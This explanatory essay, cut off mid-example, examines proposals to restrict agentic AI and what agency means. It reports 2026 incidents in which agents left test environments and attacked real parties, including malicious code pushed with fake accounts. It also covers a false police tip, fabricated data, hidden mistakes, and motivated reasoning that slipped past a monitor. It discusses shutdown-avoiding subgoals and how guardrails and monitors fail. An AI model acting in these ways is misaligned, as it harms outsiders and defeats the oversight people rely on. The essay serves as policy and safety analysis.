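# Restricting Agentic AI to Slow Dangerous Development, and the Problem of Writing the Rule

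## What makes an AI system agentic

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal, usually through software tools. When a programmer gives a coding agent a bug to fix, the agent opens files, edits them, runs the tests and tries something else if the tests fail. A chatbot that only answers questions does none of this. Some researchers and lawmakers want to slow dangerous AI development by restricting agents and leaving other AI alone. They need a rule that developers can use to tell whether a system is restricted, but nobody has written one that is clear and covers the right systems. This is difficult partly for technical reasons, because the component that produces the output and the component that acts on it are separate pieces of software, and the qualities that make a system an agent come in degrees.

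### From one pass to a loop

Most current agents are built around a language model, a program with billions of numerical settings that its developer adjusts during training until the program predicts text well. In one pass, the model processes all the text so far and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Other software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so a 300-word answer takes several hundred passes, after which the model stops running. The philosopher Leonard Dung points out in *Understanding Artificial Agency* that a language model on its own can only output text, and that ChatGPT does nothing until someone sends it a prompt.

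A scaffold, the ordinary software around a model, turns the model into an agent by giving it tools, feeding it results and running it in a loop. The scaffold first gives the model the user's goal and a list of tools, such as a web search or a file editor. The model then outputs either a message for the user or a line in an agreed format that names a tool and gives its inputs. If the scaffold finds such a line, it runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the text and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model outputs a final answer or the scaffold reaches a limit on time or tokens.

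In *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, Raji and Bashir (2026) use travel to contrast a chatbot, which drafts the itinerary, with an agent, which also makes the booking and checks it against the user's other plans. Suppose a user asks for a hotel near a conference in Lisbon for no more than 150 euros a night.

1. The scaffold sends the model the request and a list of three tools: calendar, hotel search and booking. The model outputs a call to the calendar.
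2. The calendar returns the dates, 3 to 6 March. The model outputs a hotel search for those nights.
3. The search returns two hotels under the limit. The model outputs a booking for the nearer one, and the booking site returns an error because the last room has just gone.
4. With the error now in its text, the model outputs a booking for the second hotel, and a confirmation comes back.
5. The model outputs a short message to the user, and the loop ends.

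The user never mentioned the calendar, and no programmer wrote an instruction to fall back on the second hotel. The model generated both steps, one pass at a time. Without the booking tool, the same model would have made a decent recommendation and left the user to do the rest.

### The model and the system around it

Agency belongs to the whole system more than to the model inside it. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a language model with access to tools, which determine both what the agent can do and what it can observe. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), the first public database of deployed agents, takes the same view, listing 67 systems and leaving out models on their own.

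*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covered 30 widely used products in more depth than its predecessor. Nearly all of them run on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. So the same model can run both a chat window and an office automation that starts whenever an email arrives, with nobody watching.

How agentic a system is can also vary within a single product. Staufer and colleagues use a five-level scale based on the user's role, from L1, where the user directs the work and makes the decisions, to L5, where the user only observes. Regular chat is at L1, while a "deep research" mode in the same product can reach L3 to L5. They rate ChatGPT Agent, which can operate websites for its user, at L2 to L4, and the Comet browser from the AI search company Perplexity at L4 to L5. Anyone writing a list of agentic products would have to specify which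 mode of each product they meant.

It is also often unclear whose system an agent is. HubSpot, a business software company, sells a builder for office agents called Breeze. OpenAI supplies the models, HubSpot supplies the scaffold, and the customer picks the triggers and decides which actions need approval. Neither HubSpot nor the customer fully controls the resulting agent or sees everything the other put into it.

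### Four properties, each a matter of degree

"AI agent" has no widely accepted definition. Researchers have proposed formal definitions and governments have written official ones, but the first index relied on a looser description by Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*. They treated agency as a matter of degree. They named four properties that increase a system's agency, especially in combination, and worded each as "the degree to which" something holds.

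Underspecification is the degree to which the system can achieve a goal that people give it without concrete instructions for how to do it. The goal "make money" leaves nearly every step for the system to work out, whereas "rename these files by date" leaves almost none.

Directness of impact is the degree to which the system's actions affect the world with no human in between. An email program can draft a message for the user to copy out, prepare one for the user to send with a click, or send it on its own. Dung describes similar levels. At the lowest, a person is "in the loop" and takes all the actions, while the AI only supplies information. Higher up, the AI acts and a person "on the loop" supervises and corrects it. At the highest, no one assists or monitors the AI.

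Goal-directedness is the degree to which the system acts as if it had been designed or trained to achieve a particular measurable objective. Dung tests for it by asking whether assuming that a system has goals helps predict what it does. This doesn't help with a pocket calculator, because there is no state of affairs it keeps returning to. It helps a good deal with a chess program, because an opponent who assumes the program is trying to capture the queen will predict its moves better. More demanding forms of goal-directedness involve calculating the expected value of each possible action and taking the best one.

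Long-term planning is the degree to which the system makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or makes predictions far into the future. The hotel booking took four linked tool calls, while a software project can take thousands.

Chan and colleagues illustrate the combination with a literature review. Someone who uses a search engine types the queries, opens the papers, follows up their references and writes the review. A more agentic system needs only the topic. It searches and reads on its own, and the user no longer has a say in which papers are relevant.

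A yes-or-no definition needs a cutoff on these scales, and the two indexes set different ones. Casper and colleagues required a combination of the four properties "to some significant degree" and excluded anything not meaningfully more agentic than ChatGPT-4o, a standard chatbot of 2024. Staufer and colleagues reworked the list into autonomy, goal complexity, interaction with the environment and generality, and set practical minimums: at least three tool calls without help, write access to a computer, and the ability to choose among tools. These criteria are adequate for a catalogue, since nobody is fined over a doubtful entry.

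Dung describes agency as a profile on five dimensions (goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and acting for reasons). He argues that it doesn't always make sense to ask which of two systems has more agency, because one may rank higher on planning and the other on efficacy. A legal threshold on "agency" would therefore have to specify how to weigh the dimensions against each other, and neither Chan's four properties nor Dung's five dimensions include a way to do this.

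### Agency, autonomy and intelligence

Two neighbouring ideas are easy to confuse with agency. Agency is how far a system pursues goals through actions it selects itself. Autonomy is how far it acts without a person approving each step. Chan and colleagues give factory robots as the example that separates the two: many run for long stretches with no operator, but they only repeat set movements on the product in front of them, so they have autonomy and no agency. The reverse also exists. Three of the developer tools in the 2025 index ask the user to confirm sensitive operations such as editing files or running commands. A tool like that may have worked out the entire plan and still be unable to take a step of it alone. (Usage varies. Dung, for one, counts a system as autonomous if it can start acting unprompted and relies on what it has learned.)

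Intelligence, meaning the ability to solve hard problems, is also distinct from agency. A model that proves a difficult theorem in a single answer, without tools, is highly intelligent but barely an agent. A robot vacuum cleaner is less intelligent but more of an agent. The two are still related. Dung expects the ability to plan over long periods to rise with general intelligence, and in practice a developer can make an agent much more capable by putting a stronger model into an old scaffold, without changing the scaffold's code.

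Calling an AI system agentic does not imply that it has wishes of its own. Miehling and colleagues define agency as the freedom to decide how to reach a goal that comes from outside the system. Staufer and colleagues use words like "choose" and "pursue" as shorthand for computation and make no claim about intention or consciousness.

### What agents can do in late 2026

The usual yardstick is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. If t is the time a human needs, the agent's chance of success is roughly

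p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon: at t = h the chance is one half. The horizon measures how hard a task is, and people often misread it as how long an agent can keep running. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts its successor, Opus 4.6, at about twelve hours, with an error range of 5 to 66 hours because the test set had so few very long tasks. By May METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November, with much longer tasks in the test set.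 *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

The growth rate of AI time horizons looks solid, but their level is less certain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If the same margin applies to the November figure, "a week" might mean anything from two days to a little over two weeks. A tenfold increase in the horizon also doesn't always reflect the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*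 (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 minutes and of 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

The larger doubt concerns the kind of task, because METR's standard tasks are self-contained and a computer can check whether they were done successfully. The November update also included work that calls for judgment, and models did poorly on it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of them useful. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an "automated research intern" able to do tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but only well-defined ones and under human direction. Two months later, the company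 said its agents succeeded on 46% of delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that, at 80% reliability, METR-style estimates of time horizons are 33 times longer than the horizon OpenAI measures on its own internal work, and 41 times longer than Google's. He derives the METR-style figures by converting scores from a different capability index, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but it is hard to dispute that the METR-style estimates are longer. An agent in late 2026 can complete a well-defined, checkable task that would take a person about a week, but it fails about half the time on an ordinary research task that would take a person an afternoon.

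### Five test systems

A proposed rule is easiest to judge on concrete cases. These five recur throughout.

- System A is a chatbot that remembers the conversation. It answers, waits, and uses earlier messages when it answers again.
- System B is a coding agent that works for hours on a large program, running commands and correcting its own mistakes.
- System C is a fixed script that sends a company's invoices on the first of every month. It contains no AI.
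- System D is a question-answering model with no tools. Its user keeps asking it what to do next, and does it.
- System E is a group of agents that share one task: one splits up the work, others do the pieces, another checks them.

On Chan's four properties they score roughly as follows.

| System | Leaves the method open | Acts without a person | Pursues a goal | Plans ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
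| A: chatbot with memory | Somewhat | No | Weakly | Little |
| B: coding agent | Very much | Yes | Strongly | Over hours |
| C: invoice script | Not at all | Yes | Hardly | No |
| D: model with an obedient user | Very much | No | Only together with its user | As far as the questions go |
| E: group of agents | Very much | Yes | Strongly as a group | Far as a group, little for some members |

B is clearly agentic, and A is close to the chatbot that the first index used as its lower limit. C is like the factory robot. It may send hundreds of invoices without anyone's approval, but all of its steps were coded in advance. It would become more agentic if the company let a model decide which late payers to chase and what to write to them. Business platforms already sell such automations.

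D is a difficult case for another reason. On Dung's ladder it lacks even minimal efficacy, because a human does all the acting. But a user who carries out every suggestion without thinking is doing the scaffold's job. Together, D and the user could do nearly what B would do with the same model, only more slowly.

E makes it hard to decide where to draw the boundary. Miehling and colleagues argue that a collection of fairly simple agents can have abilities, and a kind of collective agency, that no member has. An inspector who examined the members one by one might find a planner with no tools and several workers that each make two or three tool calls and stop.

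## Why restrict agents instead of all advanced AI

The idea of restricting agents but not other AI goes back to two blog posts that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published in May 2023. Agents barely existed as products then. GPT-4 was two months old, and the best-known agent was Auto-GPT, a free program that ran OpenAI's models in a loop and often got stuck. Bengio was thinking about future systems that would be more intelligent than any person and would act in the world without anyone checking what they did.

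### The two proposals

In *AI Scientists*, Bengio suggested "banning powerful autonomous AI systems that can act in the world" unless someone proves them safe. He wanted to keep AI that reads data and proposes theories but doesn't run experiments. Such a system would have no goals and make no plans, but it could still be very useful in medicine or climate science. People would get those benefits without first solving the alignment problem of making an AI system reliably do what people intend.

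Bengio's *How Rogue AIs may Arise* adds a capability threshold. He wrote that banning AI systems that have autonomy and agency and are more capable than GPT-4 "would be a good start", and that this would require both national laws and a treaty. He thought rival powers had a reason to sign because a rogue AI would endanger people of every nationality, and he compared this to the fear of nuclear war that brought the United States and the Soviet Union to negotiate. In the other post he was less hopeful, and wondered whether the current world order could manage it.

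"Proven safe" had a fairly exact meaning for Bengio. Developers test a model by trying a finite number of questions and looking at the answers, which tells them little about the questions they didn't try. He wanted a calculation before every action instead. Many theories of how the world works fit the same data, so a cautious system should average over all of them:

P(harm | action, data) = sum over theories of P(theory | data) × P(harm | action, theory)

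The system doesn't act if the probability of disaster, averaged over the possible theories according to how likely each is, exceeds a tiny limit that people have chosen. Suppose the evidence on a new drug fits two theories. The first, with a 99% probability, is that the drug is harmless. The second, with a 1% probability, is that it has a 50% chance of causing a disaster. A system that relied only on the more likely theory would release the drug. Averaging over both gives a 0.5% chance of disaster, which is 5,000 times too high if the limit is one in a million. Bengio acknowledged that nobody can do the exact calculation for realistic problems, and hoped that large neural networks would learn to approximate it. Until they do, a rule that bans agents "unless proven safe" amounts to an outright ban.

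### The argument from subgoals

Bengio assumes that brains are biological machines, so people can in principle build a machine that learns as well as a human does. He also assumes that such a machine would soon overtake humans, because it could copy itself, pool what the copies learned and read far faster than any person. The rest of his argument is about what happens when someone gives such a machine a goal.

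1. A person gives the system a goal. Ordinary language is enough, so almost anyone can do it.
2. The system works out intermediate goals. To cure cancer, for example, it might set out to disrupt the mechanism that hides cancer cells from the immune system. People can't easily foresee what these subgoals will be.
3. Some subgoals help with almost any goal. A system that has been switched off achieves nothing, so avoiding shutdown is useful, and so are more computing power and more control over its surroundings. Researchers call these instrumental goals.
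4. Subgoals can conflict with human interests. Anyone who might switch the system off is now in its way. Or the person who set the goal was careless about what counted as harm: in one of Bengio's examples, a system with orders to fix climate change designs a virus to reduce the human population.
5. The more capable the system is, the more damage a small mismatch does, and the harder it is for people to correct.

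The rule singles out agents because they have goals and the means to act on them. A system needs a goal to have subgoals, and it needs some means of acting to carry them out by itself. Steps 1 to 4 all depend on the system having a goal, while intelligence makes the outcome worse at step 5.

He adds two other ways for things to go wrong. First, developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for success, and a clever enough agent might find a way to tamper with the reward. It would then have a reason to stop people from undoing the change. Second, competing companies and armies that find more autonomous systems more effective will choose and copy them, so autonomy spreads even if nobody sets out to build something dangerous. That is a reason to have a law rather than leave the decision to each developer.

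Step 3 is the weakest. Bengio says we can expect subgoals of avoiding shutdown, but he doesn't show it. Avoiding shutdown would help a system a lot with a goal that takes ten years, but hardly at all with booking a hotel by this evening. How far ahead a system plans may therefore matter more than whether it is an agent, and some proposals use that to decide which systems to restrict.

Bengio also considers the objection that harm is possible but not necessarily likely. He agrees, but argues for caution because nobody yet knows how to align such a system. How convincing this is depends on how bad one thinks the worst case would be. Even if every step of the argument holds, it shows only that a non-agentic system lacks this particular route to harm, not that it is safe.

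### A good idea without a rule

In June 2023, one sympathetic commenter replied that restricting agents would be a far better way to slow dangerous AI than the other proposed methods if developers had a clear guideline to follow, but that Bengio had not supplied one.

Restricting agents is better targeted than the alternatives, but the rule is harder to apply. Limits on training compute, the most common alternative, are easy to measure but treat an agent and a harmless scientific model of the same size alike. A general pause is even less targeted. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a temporary pause on new frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. According to Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind echoed the call. Such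 a pause would stop work on a new theorem prover that had no tools but leave every existing agent running, while a ban on agents would allow the theorem prover and stop the agents. But a company knows whether it is training a new frontier model, whereas Bengio's posts give it no way to tell whether it is building a forbidden agent.

His one attempt at a definition covers too much. He writes that an autonomous goal-directed entity sets its own goals, which may be subgoals of a goal that people provided, and tries to achieve them. The hotel-booking agent meets this definition when it decides to look up the conference dates. The other half of his test, "beyond GPT-4", described systems that didn't exist in May 2023 but would now cover nearly every agent on sale, including those that run on small, cheap models.

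Bengio has since put much of his effort into building a non-agentic alternative. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit that is developing a system called Scientist AI, which is meant partly to check the actions that companies' agents propose.

### What agents did in 2026

In 2023 the argument relied on thought experiments. Since then agents have done several things their developers did not want, and the best-documented case comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. In July 2026 AISI was testing how well several models could break into computer systems. Each agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and the safeguards that normally limit hacking were off.

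UK AISI ran this challenge 122 times, and in ten runs an agent left the exercise and acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 acted this way in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to an open-source software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

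Mythos 5's goal was to get the protected data. Nobody had told it to attack a stranger's project, but it generated the attack as a subgoal, as in step 2 of Bengio's argument.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, restaged the incident with simulated tools and no internet. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its record of the work so far with a summary. The researchers added facts to this summary showing that the maintainer was a real outsider and the internet was real. They then either let the agent continue for up to 50 turns or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

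After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds, but it still attacked in every run after 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in three models.

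The strongest evidence for restricting agents in particular is that the same model, given the same facts, warned correctly when asked a question but did the harmful thing when it had a task to finish. In terms of the test systems, it was safer as D than as B. Even as an adviser, it wasn't reliable. When asked whether the maintainer was real, all the models sometimes gave reasons that made no sense. Mythos 5 often took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files.

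The bad reasons all favored the conclusion that the target was simulated and the attack therefore acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and think the motive was to complete the task, though they say this is hard to establish. They found no sign of an agent trying to protect itself. So the incident supports the part of Bengio's argument about unforeseen and harmful subgoals, but not the part about avoiding shutdown.

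To find out how common the behaviour was, the same researchers wrote 100 simulated security challenges and tested eight models on them. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. In the runs where a model didn't try, they looked at the reasons in its output.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
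| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's 0% rate is not very reassuring, because the model mostly refrained from attacking when it predicted that the attack would fail. The rate then rose from 0% to 7% to 32% across three increasingly capable OpenAI models. The rate for Anthropic's models fell steeply after Mythos 5, but the newer models also identified the situation as a possible alignment test much more often, which may explain the drop. GPT-6 Astra's rate is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs its reasoning included a statement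 that the tool results were fabricated.

Other cases were milder and closer to everyday use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models that exploited a flaw to run commands on a server, got around a restriction on data that required a fee or an access token, used link shorteners to escape a tool's limits, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. In the last case, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a page about an unsolved murder and sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip. According to Anthropic's explanation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things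 and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". The tip ended up as spam, and the police did not pass it on to investigators.

OpenAI has had similar trouble. Wheatley reports six incidents over six months in which its agents made up data, moved files onto the public internet without permission or hid their mistakes. Before that, several of its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

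Serious cases still look rare. Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access, and it found the four security incidents the company already knew about and no others at least as serious. AISI's figures come from hard hacking exercises with the safeguards off, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they have no evidence on how far the behaviour extends to other kinds of work. Still, the incidents show that agents from at least two leading developers sometimes cause trouble while pursuing a harmless goal, with no malicious user involved.

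### The benefits a ban would forgo

The most obvious objection to restricting agents is that people want them. Almost nobody relied on agents in May 2023, so a ban then would have caused almost no disruption. In late 2026 an agent can finish some well-defined jobs that take a person a week, and a ban that covered such agents would remove products that companies use every day.

Bengio answers that a ban would not affect the AI that helps scientists understand diseases and the climate. That is fair for pure theory, but his ideal system never runs an experiment, so people would have to do all the laboratory work. And most of what agents do today isn't science. A programmer who lost system B could put the same model in the position of system D and carry out its suggestions by hand. But on a project that takes thousands of tool calls, the programmer would have to copy across thousands of commands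 and paste back the results, which would use up most of the time the model saved.

Bengio expects companies and armies to compete for agents because agents work better, so he thinks rules in one country are not enough. This partly concedes that restricting agents would mean real losses. The exception for systems proven safe does little to reduce those losses while nobody can prove a system safe.

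A narrower ban would block fewer useful systems. Bengio wrote about *powerful* autonomous systems, and he wasn't worried about a booking assistant with a spending limit. But a narrower rule would have to define "powerful", and GPT-4 no longer works as the benchmark.

### Misuse of AI that doesn't act

A model with no goals, such as System D, can still help a person who has bad ones, so its danger depends on who carries out its advice. Bengio acknowledges that nobody knows how to train an AI system that malicious people can't use to produce disinformation or get instructions for a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Developers train chatbots to refuse such requests, but he points out that users found ways around ChatGPT's restrictions within a few months.

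Harm is harder to carry out when a person has to do all the work, because people need sleep, lack skills, lose their nerve, get caught and can't copy themselves. Bengio's greatest worry about malicious users is that one person could give an agent a murderous goal and leave the rest to it. A ban on agents would prevent this if people obeyed it, but those most determined to do harm are the least likely to obey, and a scaffold is ordinary software that a competent programmer can write. Bengio sees this as a political and legal problem that better technical guidelines won't solve.

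So the objection shows that a ban on agents would not be enough by itself, but the ban could still help.

### Whether ordinary engineering is enough

Perhaps agents need only the care that other complicated software gets, not a ban. The incidents offer some support for this. AISI had deliberately left the internet connected. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes three earlier break-ins to an outside company's misconfigured test environment, which reached the real internet. Both organisations had switched off safeguards that protect ordinary users. The attack on the open-source project failed because a maintainer read the code before accepting it, as maintainers have always done. Järviniemi and colleagues themselves call it essential to build test environments in which an agent can't do harm even if it tries.

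By the time it published its October report, Anthropic had turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring works. That should work, but it does so by taking away the agent's means to act on the world, which Bengio proposed to do by law. It also doesn't help with products, because a customer who buys a booking agent needs it to reach the real booking site.

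For agents that must stay connected, the main safeguard is monitoring, and its record in 2026 was poor. OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face several weeks later, from Hugging Face. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to tell them about the false tip. Motivated reasoning also makes monitoring harder. Anthropic's analysis of one of its incidents found that its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's written reasoning made the action look justified. Better training may help. The drop from 60% to 0.3% between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 would be excellent news if it reflected better behaviour rather than better recognition of tests, but nobody can yet tell which it reflects.

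Wheatley reports that OpenAI has said alignment and monitoring are not good enough for the industry to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". This suggests that OpenAI doubts ordinary engineering can handle the problem. The case for relying on ordinary engineering is still reasonable for today's agents, because the failures were uncommon and did little damage, and most had a known fix. It is much weaker for the systems Bengio had in mind, because the maintainer who reads the code will not always be as capable as the system that wrote it.

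## Whether a non-agentic AI can be kept non-agentic

A ban on agents would sacrifice less if a lot of useful AI stayed legal and people couldn't easily turn it into agents. The main candidate for such AI is Scientist AI, a design under development at Bengio's nonprofit LawZero that would explain and predict without having goals of its own. The argument that such a model could lack goals is fairly good, although nobody has tested it on a working system. But a user who wants an agent can supply the goal from outside with ordinary software.

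### From AI Scientist to Scientist AI

Bengio's 2023 design uses two neural networks. The first generates theories that fit the data, producing more probable theories more often, and so approximates P(theory | data), the probability of a theory given the data. The second answers questions by averaging the predictions of those theories, and so approximates P(answer | question, data).

He called the first network the AI Scientist and considered it the safest kind of AI. He called the second the AI Agent, because people can use its answers to act. If the question contains a goal and the latest measurements from the world, the answer is the next action to take.

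*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) combined both networks in one design called Scientist AI. It renamed the question-answerer the inference machine and described the whole system as non-agentic. By 2026 LawZero was calling the central component the Predictor. A user gives it a statement, and it returns the probability that the statement is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, it gives a probability of 0.05 that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030.

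### Taking out the goals and most of the actions

Bengio and his co-authors say that a dangerous agent needs three things, each a matter of degree: intelligence, affordances (the actions open to it) and goal-directedness. They argue that removing any one would prevent most ways of losing control of AI. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence but limits both affordances and goal-directedness, in case one safeguard fails.

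The model can only output probabilities. For a given question and given data, only one probability is correct, so the model has no choice to make about its answer. A chatbot asked about a diet can respond in many ways, some of them flattering, but the question "How likely is this diet to lower my blood pressure?" has one correct answer, even if the model only approximates it.

A question can lack a single correct probability in two cases. In the first, its premise is impossible, so the calculation divides zero by zero and a hidden goal could influence the answer unnoticed. Bengio and colleagues would have the system reject such questions. In the second, the prediction changes what it predicts. If a trusted AI system predicts that a bank will probably fail, customers withdraw their money and the bank fails, but a reassuring forecast might also have come true. One remedy is to ask the system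 what would happen if nobody ever read its answer.

The 2025 paper defines goal-directedness as preferring one outcome to another when all else is equal. A chess program, for example, prefers winning. A program trained only to match its data when sorting photos of cats and dogs has no such preference, but it gets one if the developer penalizes mistakes about cats twice as heavily. Language models can pick up goals from the people whose writing they imitate and from reinforcement learning, which rewards them for answers that people like. The design tries to keep the AI from acquiring goals in either way.

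- Software labels the training data before training starts. Measurements and proofs go in as facts. Nearly everything else goes in as a record that a certain person wrote a certain thing, and the model has to estimate separately whether it is true. LawZero calls this contextualization. A model trained this way should learn to explain a liar without learning to lie.
- Training scores the model only on how well it accounts for a fixed set of data, and never on what happened after someone used its answers. LawZero calls this consequence-invariance.
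- The model keeps no memory between questions, so it has nowhere to store a plan.

A model might still end up with a hidden goal by accident. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to show that this is very unlikely. Their main result is

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

Every predictor that random starting values could produce can be grouped by how closely it matches the ideal answers, and R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the most that training can multiply that share. C is expected to be small because training never rewards harmful consequences, and R is expected to be tiny because serious harm takes many wrong answers that fit together. In one example, the predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies, and harming 100 users takes 100 wrong approvals per user, or 10,000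 in total. If 1% of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10^-20,000.

That number is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. Real errors are seldom independent. A predictor that misses one kind of manipulation would probably miss it in most of the conversations. The proof is short if one accepts the assumption about C, but nobody can compute C or R in practice, as the paper acknowledges. So the theorem mostly clarifies what would have to be true for its conclusion to hold. The training method does remove the best-understood reasons for a model to develop goals, which has some value.

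### Vetoing an agent's actions

LawZero also wants to use the model as a guardrail for other AI systems. When an agent proposes an action, the model estimates the probability that the action would break a safety rule under at least one plausible reading of the rule. If the probability is above a threshold, ordinary software blocks the action.

The 2026 version compares two futures:

added risk = log-odds(harm, if released) − log-odds(harm, if withheld)

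LawZero illustrates this with a user who asks whether a certain procedure would yield five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would. The system then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, and returns "noprediction" instead. If the chance of harm without the answer were 1%, releasing it would raise the odds of harm from 1:99 to 3:7, an increase of about 42 times.

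A guardrail of this kind might have done better than Anthropic's monitor, which Mythos 5's written reasoning would probably have got past. In theory, Scientist AI would record that reasoning as something an agent wrote and estimate separately whether the target was really simulated. Bengio and colleagues expect the model to have some resistance to manipulative text, but their proof does not cover such attacks.

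The guardrail has several practical problems. It has to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, so LawZero or its partners would have to keep up with the biggest developers. Small risks also add up. An agent that makes 5,000 tool calls, each with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, has a total risk of about 0.5%, even if each call passes the guardrail's check. The 2026 paper says a real deployment would need a way to tie the limit for each step to a limit for the whole run. Its analysis also assumes that withholding an answer is the safe option, but an agent stopped halfway through moving a hospital's records may leave them in a worse state than before. Finally, people have to specify which outcomes count as harm, and the paper doesn't settle how.

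### What exists in late 2026

There are no published results on how well any of this works, including how many harmful actions the guardrail would catch, how many harmless ones it would block, and whether the Predictor would forecast better than an ordinary language model. The July 2026 paper lists requirements for contextualization but gives no finished algorithm and leaves the experiments for later. In late November, LawZero's research page featured one experiment, which didn't involve a Scientist AI and tested whether existing Llama, Olmo and Qwen models can detect interference with their internal activations.

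LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany had committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars to it. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that LawZero had about 40 staff in July and that its immediate goal was a guardrail to attach to other companies' models. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

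Those first products may lack the properties that make the design interesting. The 2025 plan was to fine-tune an existing language model as a guardrail first and train a Scientist AI from scratch later. A model initially trained to imitate people could retain their goals, and the plan allows for weaker assurances in the short term. A lawmaker who wants to ban agents now can't point to Scientist AI as a ready replacement.

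### Turning system D into an agent

Suppose LawZero succeeds completely, and the model in system D is a perfect Predictor, honest and without goals, tools or memory. Its user runs a small online shop and wants sales to rise by 10% this month.

At first the user asks the AI about one idea, gets a probability and decides what to do. Nobody would call the AI an agent at this point. Then, to avoid typing each question, the user writes a short program.

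1. *The loop.* The program takes a list of possible actions and asks the Predictor about each one: "If the shop does this, sales will be up 10% by the end of the month." It picks the action with the highest probability, waits for the result and starts again. The goal is now in the program.
2. *The memory.* The program saves every action and result in a file and puts the file into the next question. The Predictor still remembers nothing, and would give the same answer to the same question, but the question is different every time because the file keeps growing.
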